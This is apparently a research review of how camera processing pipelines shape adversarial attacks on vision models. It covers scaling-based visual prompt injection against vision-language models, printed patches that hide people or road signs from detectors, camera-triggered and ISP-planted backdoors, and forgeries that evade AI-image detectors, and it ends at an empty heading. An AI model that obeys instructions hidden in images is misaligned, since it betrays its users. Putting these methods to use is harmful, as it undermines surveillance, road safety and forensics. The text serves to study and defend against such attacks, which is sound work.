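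The difference between the two images consists of copies of the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1), multiplied by 20. In the anti-aliased version of bicubic scaling, the four central weights are 29, 111, 111 and 29, each divided by 256. When the pattern falls under these weights, its contributions cancel:

29 · 1 − 111 · 3 + 111 · 3 − 29 · 1 = 0

They also cancel at the pattern's other positions when weighted. An algorithm that kept every second pixel would preserve differences of up to 60 levels. When the differences cancel, a person sees two different pictures, such as a 3 and an 8, but the model receives the same image for both.

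Attackers can also use scaling against models that combine images and language, because such a model may follow written instructions in a picture. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) hid instructions that became readable only after scaling and tested them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in public use at the time. Their method adjusted each image according to the model's replies and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. The gap suggests that the details of a deployed system's processing affect whether an attack succeeds, and that an attacker can work around them without knowing them in advance.

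*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition of success. A model must not report the hidden instruction when the image is 512 by 512 pixels, but must report it when the image is 64 by 64. The smaller size is deliberately extreme, so the researchers also tested the same images at 128, 224 and 336 pixels. Their definition compares a model's answers at two sizes and doesn't establish that a person would overlook the instruction.

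Scaling attacks are easiest when the attacker supplies an image file and so controls every pixel. In the survey by Kühr and colleagues, two of the three scaling attacks start from a digital image inside the vehicle's software. The third starts from the physical scene, but requires special equipment and works from less than a metre away. The survey rates all three as medium risk.

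## Physical attacks photographed by different cameras

Many kinds of camera may record a printed pattern in a public place, and the attacker rarely knows which. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 centimetres wide to hide the person holding it from an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds. With the patch pasted into test photographs, the detector found 26% of the people, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. While computing the patch, they randomly varied its size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise, but they did not model a camera's image signal processing pipeline.

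In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed a person carrying this patch with two cameras and four phones. The patch hid the person in 35% of the images from the Canon and in none from the iPhone. The detector's confidence in a second person, who stood in the same scene without a patch, changed little from camera to camera.

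Each of these percentages is based on only 20 images, five from each of four sessions. If the patch worked equally well on all six devices, differences this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Simulation gives firmer evidence that processing matters. When Wei and colleagues changed only the simulated ISP applied to an image, the detector's confidence in a person with a different patch fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

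### A game between the patch and the camera

Wei and colleagues wanted a patch that would work on cameras they had never examined. They trained a proxy with six adjustable settings for denoising and for colour and tone correction. They used 2,270 image pairs from an open-source ISP simulator, so they needed no access to a real camera's ISP. Their proxy covers a range of possible ISPs, whereas each of Phan and colleagues' proxies imitates one chip.

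The patch and the settings then compete:

max over P, min over Θ: L( g(x with h̃(P, Θ) pasted in), y )

Here P is the patch, Θ the six settings, h̃ the proxy, x a photograph of people, g the detector and y the correct answer. The loss L measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer. Training alternates between two stages:

1. Hold the settings fixed and adjust the patch for 20 steps to increase the loss.
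2. Hold the patch fixed and adjust the settings for 20 steps to reduce the loss, which means searching for the processing that weakens the patch most.

An attacker could instead pick random settings at every step, which is simpler and improves the patch's average performance. The two approaches can lead to different patches. Suppose one patch succeeds 90% of the time without denoising and 30% with it, while another succeeds 55% of the time either way. The first has the higher average, 60%, but the game would produce the second because its worst case is better.

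In the simulation, the proxy processes only the patch, which the program then pastes into a finished photograph. A real camera's ISP processes the patch together with its surroundings, so the surroundings can affect denoising and local tone mapping. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not model exposure time, aperture or the sensor's sensitivity setting.

### Results on six devices

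The table shows how often each printed patch hid the person from YOLOv5, the detector that Wei and colleagues used to compute their own patches. T-SEA is a rival attack from 2023. The two ablations are versions of the camera-agnostic patch, each missing one component.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
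| Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Ablation: no ISP proxy | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| Ablation: random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| Full camera-agnostic patch | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

The full patch succeeded on every device. The rise from 70.0% to 95.8%, or from 84 to 115 hidden people out of 120, is far too large to be chance, even with so few images. Random ISP settings did no better than leaving the ISP out, so the whole gain on real devices came from the game.

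The version without a proxy already worked 70% of the time, so most of the advantage over the 2019 patch does not come from modelling the ISP. Part of it may come from the detector, since Thys and colleagues designed their patch against the older YOLOv2.

It is harder to tell whether the full patch depends less on the camera or is just stronger. Its results span 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for each ablation, but a stronger patch would produce a narrower spread anyway. If the true success rate were 70% on every device, six samples of 20 images would typically span about 25 points by chance. If it were 96%, they would span about 10.

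A single photograph can misrepresent the overall results. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the patch computed without a proxy failed on the Redmi, where the detector was 92% confident, and succeeded on the iPhone. Across all the images, however, the same patch did better on the Redmi than on the iPhone.

### Results with simulated ISPs

The digital test is larger, with 855 people in 288 photographs. Wei and colleagues added the patches to the image files and applied four ISP settings. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the detector's average precision, an accuracy score out of 100. The success rate here is the share of previously detected people whom the detector no longer finds.

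| Patch | No simulated ISP | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% / 81.7 | 14.9% / 79.3 | 11.0% / 80.2 | 10.9% / 79.8 | 8.5% / 80.1 |
| Thys and colleagues | 19.7% / 67.7 | 38.3% / 60.4 | 30.4% / 65.8 | 28.2% / 64.5 | 22.9% / 68.6 |
| T-SEA | 44.5% / 21.2 | 53.0% / 27.0 | 52.7% / 22.8 | 44.7% / 26.3 | 47.4% / 24.7 |
| Camera-agnostic patch | 54.4% / 37.7 | 64.5% / 24.3 | 73.8% / 25.7 | 57.4% / 37.8 | 68.2% / 31.8 |

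The camera-agnostic patch has the highest success rate in every column, but that rate still varies by 16 points across the four simulated ISPs, about twice as much as T-SEA's. Its rates are also well below those on the real devices, probably because the digital test counts detections with a confidence as low as 0.001, while the physical test appears to ignore those below 0.25.

These figures also show that processing can help a patch as well as weaken it, which casts doubt on the method's assumption that the ISP is, as Wei and colleagues describe it, a natural defender against attacks. They tested eight attacks with four simulated ISPs, and in 31 of the 32 combinations the attack succeeded more often than without the ISP. Some of the increase arises because the pictures are harder for the detector in general, as the figures for random noise show. The test photographs had also already been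 through a real camera's ISP, so the simulation processed them a second time.

T-SEA usually lowers average precision more than the camera-agnostic patch does, but it has a lower success rate because it hides fewer people. Wei and colleagues found that T-SEA makes the detector draw many extra boxes, and false boxes lower average precision just as missed people do. For example, a detector that finds all ten people in a set of pictures but also draws 30 false boxes with higher confidence has an average precision of only 25, even though nobody is hidden. In the physical test, a box around half of the body counted as a detection, which helps explain why T-SEA almost never succeeded there.

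### Defences against the patch

Wei and colleagues then tested three defences against the printed patches. JPEG compression alters the image before detection. SAC ("segment and complete") looks for patches and removes them. Adversarial training retrains the detector on attacked images. The table shows how often each patch still hid the person, averaged over the six devices.

| Patch | No defence | JPEG compression | SAC | Adversarial training on the full patch |
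|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ISP proxy | 70.0% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| With random ISP settings | 68.3% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 4.0% |
| Full patch | 95.8% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 0.0% |

JPEG compression barely affected the full patch, because its colours are too strong for JPEG's rounding to erase. Compression made the two weaker patches more successful. SAC helped slightly in the digital test but not at all with real photographs.

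Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks, and the detector's average precision on ordinary images fell only from 85.0 to 84.6. The retrained detector scored higher, 96.3, on images with the full patch, probably because it had learned to treat the patch as a sign that a person is there. If so, the same patch on an empty wall might make it report a person who doesn't exist. The patches in this test also appear to have been computed against the original detector, and an attacker who knew about the retraining could compute a new one.

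### Printing and noise between frames

A patch can fail on a real camera for reasons other than differences between cameras. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton and colleagues computed patches for five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign. The average confidence of two detectors was 0.97 on the unaltered objects, 0.66 when the patches were added digitally, and 0.90 when they were printed and stuck on. The same stereo camera took the pictures for computing and testing the patches, so a change of camera can't explain why the printed patches worked less well.

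Biton and colleagues compared printed patches with the digital originals and found that about 99% of the pixels differed with each of their three cameras. They take this as evidence of how badly printing reproduces colour, but a pixel counts as different even if it is off by a single level. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 72% of the pixels changed between shots with the dashboard camera, 74% with the iPhone and 90% with the stereo camera. Most of the pixels would therefore have differed even without any printing error.

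The largest change at any one pixel between shots ranged from 33 to 125 levels out of 255, far beyond the usual eight-level bound on perturbations to image files. Biton and colleagues attribute the changes to the environment, but they kept the room's conditions constant, so sensor noise and the camera's automatic adjustments seem at least as likely. A printed pattern has to withstand this variation even if only one camera ever photographs it.

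One solution is to compute the patch in the real world. A projector casts it onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the program adjusts the patch and projects it again. The computation thus accounts for the colours, the light and the attacker's camera without a proxy. The gap between cameras remains if the victim's camera processes images differently.

### Distance, angle and altitude

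Position can matter more than anything the camera does. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and photographed each from about 300 positions. The patches were meant to make a classifier output a chosen label. They succeeded in 45% of the photographs overall, with large differences between positions:

| Distance | Less than 15° from the front | 15–45° | 45° or more |
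|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 m or more | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

For patches seen from the front, attacks succeeded much less often beyond 3 metres. Under 1 metre, the success rate dropped almost to zero as the patch turned away from the camera. At 1–3 metres, it did not decline steadily with angle, perhaps because the groups contain different mixtures of objects.

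Yuan and Zhang also built three-dimensional models of real scenes to compare ways of making a patch robust. Varying the patch's rotation, perspective and size while computing it gave nearly all the benefit. Varying only "camera" effects left success close to zero from most positions, but these effects were just lower resolution and coarser rounding, so the experiment didn't test a proper ISP model. The result also doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, who varied scale and angle in their attack and modelled the ISP on top of that. A patch has to work from different viewpoints before its tolerance of different ISPs matters.

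Many physical tests cover only a small range of positions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success for 24-centimetre printed patches at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. It treats 1.5 metres as the far range for surveillance, although a camera on a building is usually much farther away. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on two detectors so that it would also fool other detectors. Their physical evidence consists of example pictures from an unnamed camera, so it can't show how much the camera matters.

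From the air, hardly any fine detail is left. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how many of a patch's printed elements fall side by side within one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

R is the number of elements across the patch, s is the patch's width, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a two-metre decal with 256 elements and pixels covering 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7. The decal is only 36 pixels wide in the image, and the lens and sensor average away detail finer than a pixel before an ISP can process it.

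Shrestha and colleagues also printed and scanned 216 colours, then limited the patch to those their printer could reproduce. Compared with a patch that used a generic set of colours, it did better against three of six models that label every pixel and worse against several others. They detected no effect from printed decals, but the test was small. It could only establish that the true success rate was below 13.3%, which doesn't rule out the 12.1% they had predicted from simulation.

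*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports more success with larger prints seen from 40 to 60 metres up. In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. With real prints, the roof patch worked better. On a side street, it reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips reduced it only to 43% and 75%. The roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground can easily end up slightly out of place. The caption of the physical results table cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may be older than the paper.

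### Tests on commercial vehicles

Someone attacking a car sold to the public doesn't know its camera, ISP or model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use printed stickers to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from recognition systems. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attack wasn't computed for. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop sign recognition.

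Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it had been in view for one second, even when it was then out of sight for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. With ten independent moments and a 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives it a 65% chance of working.

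Memory can't fully explain the failures, because all six attacks also failed on the fourth car, which didn't remember signs. Its camera, ISP or model could be responsible, but testing complete cars can't show which.

Attacks that use false signs have worked much better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector detects as a road sign. They computed the posters on YOLOv5, without a model of the camera in either of the two commercial vehicles they tested. The posters made a false speed limit or "children crossing" sign appear on the vehicles' displays in 97% of drives, with ten drives for each arrangement. Of 121 people who viewed the images, 21% mistook the posters for real signs.

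The posters also fooled newer detectors in recorded video. In sunshine and from straight ahead, the false stop sign succeeded in 81% of frames with YOLOv11 and 99% with DETR, a transformer-based detector. Across all distances and angles, the stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night, while the speed limit sign's fell only from 97.7% to 96.6%.

### Does a variety of cameras protect a system?

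The failures of the older patches suggest that the camera matters. An attacker who ignores it may get a patch that works on a Canon and never on an iPhone, and Phan and colleagues' single-camera attacks mostly failed when the ISP changed. Someone who relies on a published pattern, or tests a new one with a single phone, could easily find that it doesn't work on the target camera.

But an attacker can prepare for different cameras with modest resources. Wei and colleagues used an open-source simulator and two consumer graphics cards, and their patch worked on all six devices. Ma and colleagues fooled two commercial cars without modelling the camera, probably because their posters rely on coarse shapes and colours, which every ISP must preserve to produce useful pictures. Using a variety of cameras therefore adds some work for an attacker who uses large printed patterns, but it is not a dependable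 defence.

It is less clear whether perturbations meant to go unnoticed work across cameras. An attacker can make a patch as bright and coarse as they like, but a faint perturbation may be too weak to survive several kinds of processing. None of these studies tested a faint perturbation on many cameras.

None of these studies tried to make a print that fools one camera but not another. Phan and colleagues' lens experiment comes closest, but it used a monitor instead of a print. A printed version would have to keep the fine detail that distinguishes one camera from another, which is the detail most easily lost to ink, distance and noise between frames.

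## Backdoors and forgeries that use a camera's processing traces

Every photograph carries fine detail that distinguishes its camera, even if nobody has put a pattern in the scene. An attacker can train a model to react to that detail, or copy it onto a picture that no camera took. An attacker who supplies the camera's software can also make the ISP change what the photograph shows.

### The traces a camera leaves

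Tiny manufacturing flaws make some pixels of a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others, a pattern called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 202 instead of 200, and 50.5 instead of 50. The pattern stays the same from picture to picture and differs between any two sensors, even in two phones of the same model.

Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, measure it by removing the noise from several photographs by one phone and combining what they removed:

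K = Σ (R_i · D_i) / Σ D_i²

For each pixel, D_i is the brightness in photograph i after denoising, R_i is the noise removed, and K is the estimated error in sensitivity. In the example, R is 2 when D is 200 and 0.5 when D is 50, so K is 0.01. Random noise changes from one photograph to the next and mostly cancels in the sum. To test whether the phone took a disputed picture, an investigator multiplies K by the picture's brightness at each pixel and checks how well the result matches the picture's noise.

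Phones have made this harder because their processing adds patterns that all phones of a model share. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traces false matches between Samsung phones to one such pattern. Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. At a threshold where 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone produced a match, the standard method recognised the right phone in only 11% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and software version. They then subtracted from each score the picture's average score against the other phones of the same model and software. This removed much of the shared patterns' effect and raised the rate to between 44% and 94%. The sensor's own pattern evidently survives modern processing, though no group had more than six phones and the correction assumes that the right phone is among the candidates.

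Demosaicing leaves a different trace. It calculates two-thirds of the colour values from their neighbours, which creates relationships between nearby values that repeat every two pixels. These relationships differ between cameras that weight the neighbours differently.

JPEG compression adds a third trace because cameras round the strengths of the wave patterns using different step sizes. If one camera rounds a certain wave's strength to multiples of 6 and another to multiples of 10, the stored strengths show which camera's compression settings produced the file. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) notes that such patterns can help identify the source even after someone has removed the metadata that records the camera's name and settings.

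PRNU points to a single device. Demosaicing and compression usually point only to a camera model or a version of its software.

### A backdoor set off by one phone's pictures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. The trigger is usually something added to the picture, such as a small checkerboard in one corner. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the camera as the trigger instead. Its classifier gives the attacker's target class for any picture from one chosen phone and the correct label for pictures from other phones.

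The attacker needs complete control of the training, as a company that trains models for its customers would have. After that, the attacker only has to take a photograph with the right phone.

Guo and colleagues photographed ten kinds of object with ten phones, each a different model, and used half of the 20,000 pictures for training. Ordinary classifiers concentrate on what a picture shows and tend to ignore camera traces, so Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor in three steps:

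1. A first network learns to distinguish the chosen phone's pictures from those of the other nine.
2. The part of that network that extracts camera traces goes into a second network, the teacher. The teacher learns to classify the objects, but with every picture from the chosen phone relabelled as the target class.
3. An ordinary classifier, the student, learns from the same pictures and labels and also learns to imitate the teacher's internal features.

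The customer receives only the student model, which doesn't raise suspicion because its design is standard. The relabelled pictures made up a tenth of the training set, and their pixels were unaltered.

| Classifier | Accuracy without a backdoor | Accuracy on the nine other phones | Success rate on the chosen phone | Success rate on the chosen phone, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.6% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
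| DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.2% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| VGG-11 | 91.7% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 95.1% |

The success rate in the fourth column covers all 1,000 test pictures from the chosen phone, about a tenth of which presumably showed the target object anyway. A classifier without the backdoor would therefore score nearly 10% on this measure, which hardly affects the result. The backdoor doesn't depend on what a picture shows, since it also worked on the 150 pictures in the last column, which are of objects outside the ten categories. The classifiers mislabelled only 7% to 10% of pictures from the other phones, counting errors of every kind, so those phones can rarely have triggered the backdoor by accident.

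Since each phone was a different model, the experiment can't show whether the trigger is specific to one device or shared by all phones of that model. The second is more likely, because Guo and colleagues cut the objects out of much larger pictures. The same position in two crops usually came from different parts of the sensor, so a fixed pattern of over-sensitive pixels wouldn't line up. Traces of processing, however, run through the whole picture. If the classifier relies on those, any phone of the same model would probably set off the backdoor, and an unfamiliar phone with similar processing might too. The nine phones that didn't set it off had all supplied training pictures, so they don't show how an unfamiliar phone would behave.

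Standard countermeasures did little to remove or detect the backdoor. Pruning removes neurons to try to disable the backdoor, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 95% until 40 rounds had removed about 40% of one group of layers. Neural Cleanse, a common detection method, classed the student as normal in both designs tested. Retraining the ResNet-18 student at first lowered both its accuracy and the backdoor's success rate, but both then recovered to more than 90%. The backdoor's recovery is odd, because the student could not relearn it from correctly labelled pictures. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether the retraining pictures included relabelled ones, so this result is weak evidence that the backdoor survives retraining on correctly labelled pictures.

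The backdoor stays hidden only as long as nobody but the attacker uses the chosen phone with the classifier. A customer who tested the classifier with that phone would notice at once, because nearly every picture would get the same label. The backdoor is better suited to services where people send in their own photographs than to a building's security cameras, because an intruder can't choose which camera records them.

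Like a camera-specific perturbation, this backdoor exploits a difference between cameras. But the attacker only has to make that difference recognisable to the model. This requires a set of photographs from each phone, but not a proxy for any ISP.

### An ISP trained to erase people

Some newer surveillance cameras use neural networks for parts of the ISP, such as denoising. In *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in networks of this kind. When a person wears a cloak with a particular repeated pattern, the network replaces that person with plausible background while still cleaning up the rest of the picture. Perturbation attacks on unmodified ISPs, by contrast, leave the scene recognisable and fool only the classifier. Zhu and colleagues assume that the system doesn't keep the RAW data, which would still show the person.

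The main scenario is a supply-chain attack. A malicious supplier trains the network for a camera maker that lacks the data or computing power to do so. The supplier controls the training data and procedure, but can't change the network's design or the code that runs in the camera. In a weaker scenario, the attacker can only tamper with up to 10% of the training data.

Zhu and colleagues trained the network on pictures into which they had pasted a cloaked person, with the empty background as the correct output. Many backgrounds could lie behind the person, and a network trained only to minimise its average error blends them into a blur. They therefore added a second network that scores how real the filled-in area looks, which makes the result sharper.

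They planted the backdoor in two network designs, U-Net and Restormer, for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing rain, removing haze, and converting RAW data to finished pictures. On pictures without the cloak, average accuracy fell only from 28.8 to 28.2 decibels, too small a drop for a routine quality check to flag.

The realistic test used video of a cloaked person walking about, which was run through the denoising networks. YOLO11X, then a current object detector, detected the person in 95% of the 960 original frames and in none of the frames processed by either compromised network. Without the second network's judgement, it detected the person in only 0.5% to 1.7% of frames. The 960 frames came from two video clips, so they amount to far fewer than 960 independent trials. The test also used a standard noise simulation, and it shows more about how the networks process such video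 than about how a complete camera would behave.

Zhu and colleagues then asked 89 people to pick out every image that contained a person from grids of nine. The volunteers spotted the cloaked person in 91.5% of normal images but in only 26.8% of those from the compromised networks. The paper's introduction says this deceived 73% of volunteers, but 73% is the share of judgements that missed the person. When told that an invisible person was present, more than 80% still said the person took at least some effort to find.

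The networks left shadows and reflections in place, and the illusion failed when only part of a leg was visible or when the cloak's inner side showed. An attacker who could only alter training data got worse results by altering 1% or 2% of it than by altering 5% or 10%. At the higher percentages, the filled-in areas were convincing enough to evade the detector much more often.

In a variant, a small coloured square on a stop sign is enough to make the network remove the whole sign. In printed tests with 20 signs, the sign vanished completely in 85% of trials with the square at its centre, 70% with the square in a corner, and 45% with the square just outside the sign.

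The most promising countermeasure is to search for the trigger before installing the network. The camera maker uses about 100 trusted images to compute a patch that the network will replace with the hidden background. No patch works well on a clean network, but the search usually found one that worked on the compromised networks, and for the cloak the patch resembled the real pattern. The search failed to find the trigger for the coloured-square variant in Restormer, however, so a failed search doesn't prove that a network is safe.

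Other defences also worked better on U-Net than on Restormer. Removing 90% of the neurons in one layer and retraining on clean data eliminated U-Net's backdoor with a small loss of quality, but did not remove Restormer's. A detector of general image forgery scored 0.88 on U-Net's pictures and 0.70 on Restormer's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector designed for filled-in areas did no better than guessing. Blending the original input into the output would partly reveal the person, but it would also bring back some of the noise, and an attacker who expected this defence could train the model to get around it.

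This attack exploits a weakness in one pipeline rather than natural differences between cameras. Its effect is still camera-specific, because a camera with an uncompromised ISP would record the same person wearing a conspicuous cloak. Comparing images from two cameras could therefore expose the attack if their ISPs came from different suppliers, but not if both camera brands had bought the same compromised network.

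### Generated images disguised as photographs

Forgers can add camera traces to pictures that never passed through a camera. *SpoC* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate network for each camera model to slightly alter generated faces and other images so that their camera features resembled those of real photographs from that model. Training required only a few hundred photographs from the chosen model and no access to the target forensic software.

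Four classifiers, each trained to distinguish ten camera models, attributed 56% to 73% of the forgeries to the intended model, compared with 10% by chance. Ordinary perturbations transferred much less well between classifiers. PGD attacks computed on one classifier succeeded 98% of the time against it, but at most 25% of the time against the other three. After JPEG compression at the level social networks typically apply, more than half of the forgeries still succeeded against the three classifiers tested.

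The same changes also hid the images from detectors of generated pictures. Five detectors caught 76% to nearly 100% of images from generators they had been trained on before the changes, and 4% to 46% afterwards. The tests used the image generators of 2019, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Cozzolino and colleagues imitated a camera model and did not try to reproduce the sensor pattern of a particular device.

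ISPCloak, the 2026 attack by Zhao and colleagues, makes a generated picture look as if a camera took it, without trying to imitate a specific one. The method first weakens the marks left by the image generator. A learned inverse ISP then estimates RAW data for the picture, and the method adds noise that grows with brightness, as real sensor noise does. Finally, the network converts the noisy RAW data back into a finished picture, which spreads the noise across neighbouring pixels and colours.

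The forger doesn't need a camera, knowledge of the detector or feedback from it. Processing 1,000 images took 32 seconds on one graphics card.

Zhao and colleagues tested four detectors: AIDE, SAFE, C2P-CLIP and LGrad. SAFE detects local traces of image generation, LGrad uses another network's gradients, and AIDE and C2P-CLIP build on models that relate images to language. The table gives the attack's success rate on two collections of entirely generated images and on FaceForensics++, which contains manipulated faces in real videos.

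| Detector | GenImage | WildFake | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 86.6% | 97.1% | 82.6% |
| SAFE | 81.5% | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| C2P-CLIP | 81.2% | 75.1% | 64.5% |
| LGrad | 59.1% | 54.9% | 87.7% |

These rates don't show how far the detectors' performance fell, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how many images each detector missed before the attack. On GenImage, ordinary PGD attacks computed on a substitute model also succeeded 41% to 81% of the time, and ISPCloak's success rate was 4 to 18 percentage points higher, depending on the detector.

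Their test of the separate steps, on GenImage and SAFE, helps show which steps account for the success. The last column gives their image quality measurements, converted to a typical change on the 0–255 scale.

| Steps applied | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the generator's marks | 38.4% | 0.6 levels |
| The same, plus the simulated ISP | 39.3% | 0.7 levels |
| The same, plus noise but no ISP | 62.7% | 1.6 levels |
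| All steps | 81.5% | 4.3 levels |

The success rate in the first row is suspiciously high for a change of less than one level. Either SAFE depends on extremely faint marks, or it had already missed many of these images before the change. Passing the noise through the ISP raised the success rate by 19 points, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that realistic camera traces matter. But that step also made the change to the picture almost three times as large, and an equally large change without realistic traces might have worked as well.

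The ISPCloak paper argues that current detectors look for signs of image generation and never check for camera traces. Authentic traces alone should not change such a detector's verdict, so, again, ISPCloak probably succeeds by covering the generator's marks. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six simple baseline attacks, including simulated sensor noise and camera processing. The most effective baseline against each of six detectors fooled it on between 7% and 55% of the images it had previously caught.

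ISPCloak therefore exploits a weakness in detectors rather than a difference between cameras. Zhao and colleagues say that noise simulated for one camera remains effective across different sensors, but their experiments varied the image generators and detectors, never the simulated camera.

A detector that checks for camera traces would be a harder test for ISPCloak. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a network only on photographs. The network learned to use the fine residue in small, shuffled pieces of each picture to predict recorded details such as the camera model and to rank pictures by settings such as focal length. One version of their detector, trained without any generated pictures, flags any picture whose features would be unusual for a photograph. Zhao and colleagues did not test ISPCloak on such a detector, so it is unknown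 whether its simulated traces would pass for a real camera's.

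## Defences that use the camera pipeline, and how far they hold

Because an ISP can disrupt a perturbation, a defender can process a suspect picture a second time before a model classifies it. Zhang and colleagues built such a defence in 2022. Their software converts a finished picture back to RAW data, then makes a new picture from it. The defence doesn't change the vision model, and the software can be trained without attacked images.

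The defence starts from a finished picture, although Kühr and colleagues describe it as processing RAW images through different ISPs. The camera's own ISP has therefore already acted on any perturbation in the scene.

### Back to RAW and forward again

The defence consists of three operators:

- F, a neural network with six layers, estimates the RAW image from the finished picture.
- G, a learned ISP, turns the estimated RAW image into a new picture and weakens adversarial patterns on the way.
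- S, a conventional ISP, turns the same RAW image into another picture by demosaicing it, balancing its colours, raising local contrast and applying a brightness curve. It preserves more fine detail than G, including more of the perturbation.

The software then blends the two pictures:

I′ = ω · G(F(I)) + (1 − ω) · S(F(I))

Here, I is the suspect picture and I′ is the version the model receives. Zhang and colleagues set ω to 0.7, so G contributes 70% of each pixel value and S contributes 30%. If S preserved all 4 levels of a perturbation and G preserved only 1, the blend would contain 1.9 levels.

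F outputs one colour value per pixel instead of three, so G and S must estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels. This alone would disrupt many fine patterns. To test whether RAW data matters beyond that effect, Zhang and colleagues varied the training data and the intermediate image. Real RAW images gave better protection than synthetic ones, and accuracy fell as the intermediate image became less like RAW. The comparison with synthetic data is more informative, because synthetic RAW images presumably discard just as many colour values.

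### Accuracy under attack

The supplement by Zhang and colleagues compares the defence with six others that alter the picture before classification. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that ResNet-101 labelled correctly. FGSM is a single-step version of PGD, and DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. BPDA, explained below, is the only one of these attacks designed to defeat such preprocessing.

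| Defence | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | DeepFool | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 20.71 | 21.74 | 53.16 | 0.08 |
| Rebuilding the picture from randomly chosen pixels (TVM) | 40.02 | 44.35 | 47.69 | 6.39 |
| Random resizing and padding | 34.97 | 27.75 | 73.06 | 2.66 |
| Learned denoising (HGD) | 43.85 | 50.05 | 64.34 | 0.03 |
| Moving pixels, then denoising (Pixel Deflection) | 35.14 | 34.86 | 75.97 | 1.87 |
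| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 36.51 | 48.38 | 63.68 | 0.03 |
| RAW-based defence, original | 58.85 | 66.17 | 72.04 | 14.28 |
| RAW-based defence, randomised | 54.42 | 59.03 | 68.80 | 38.85 |

The original RAW-based defence beat every rival by a wide margin under FGSM and PGD. The randomised version, which Zhang and colleagues added to withstand BPDA, lost about 3 to 7 percentage points under the other attacks. They say both versions outperform the other defences by a large margin, but two of those defences did better under DeepFool. Their main results table combines the original version's figures for ordinary attacks with the randomised version's figure for BPDA, so no single version achieved all the results in it.

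Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on unattacked pictures. The original version probably lowers it only slightly, since accuracy was 72% under DeepFool, whose perturbations are very small. The randomised version's effect is harder to judge because it processes pictures much more heavily.

### An attack that knows about the defence

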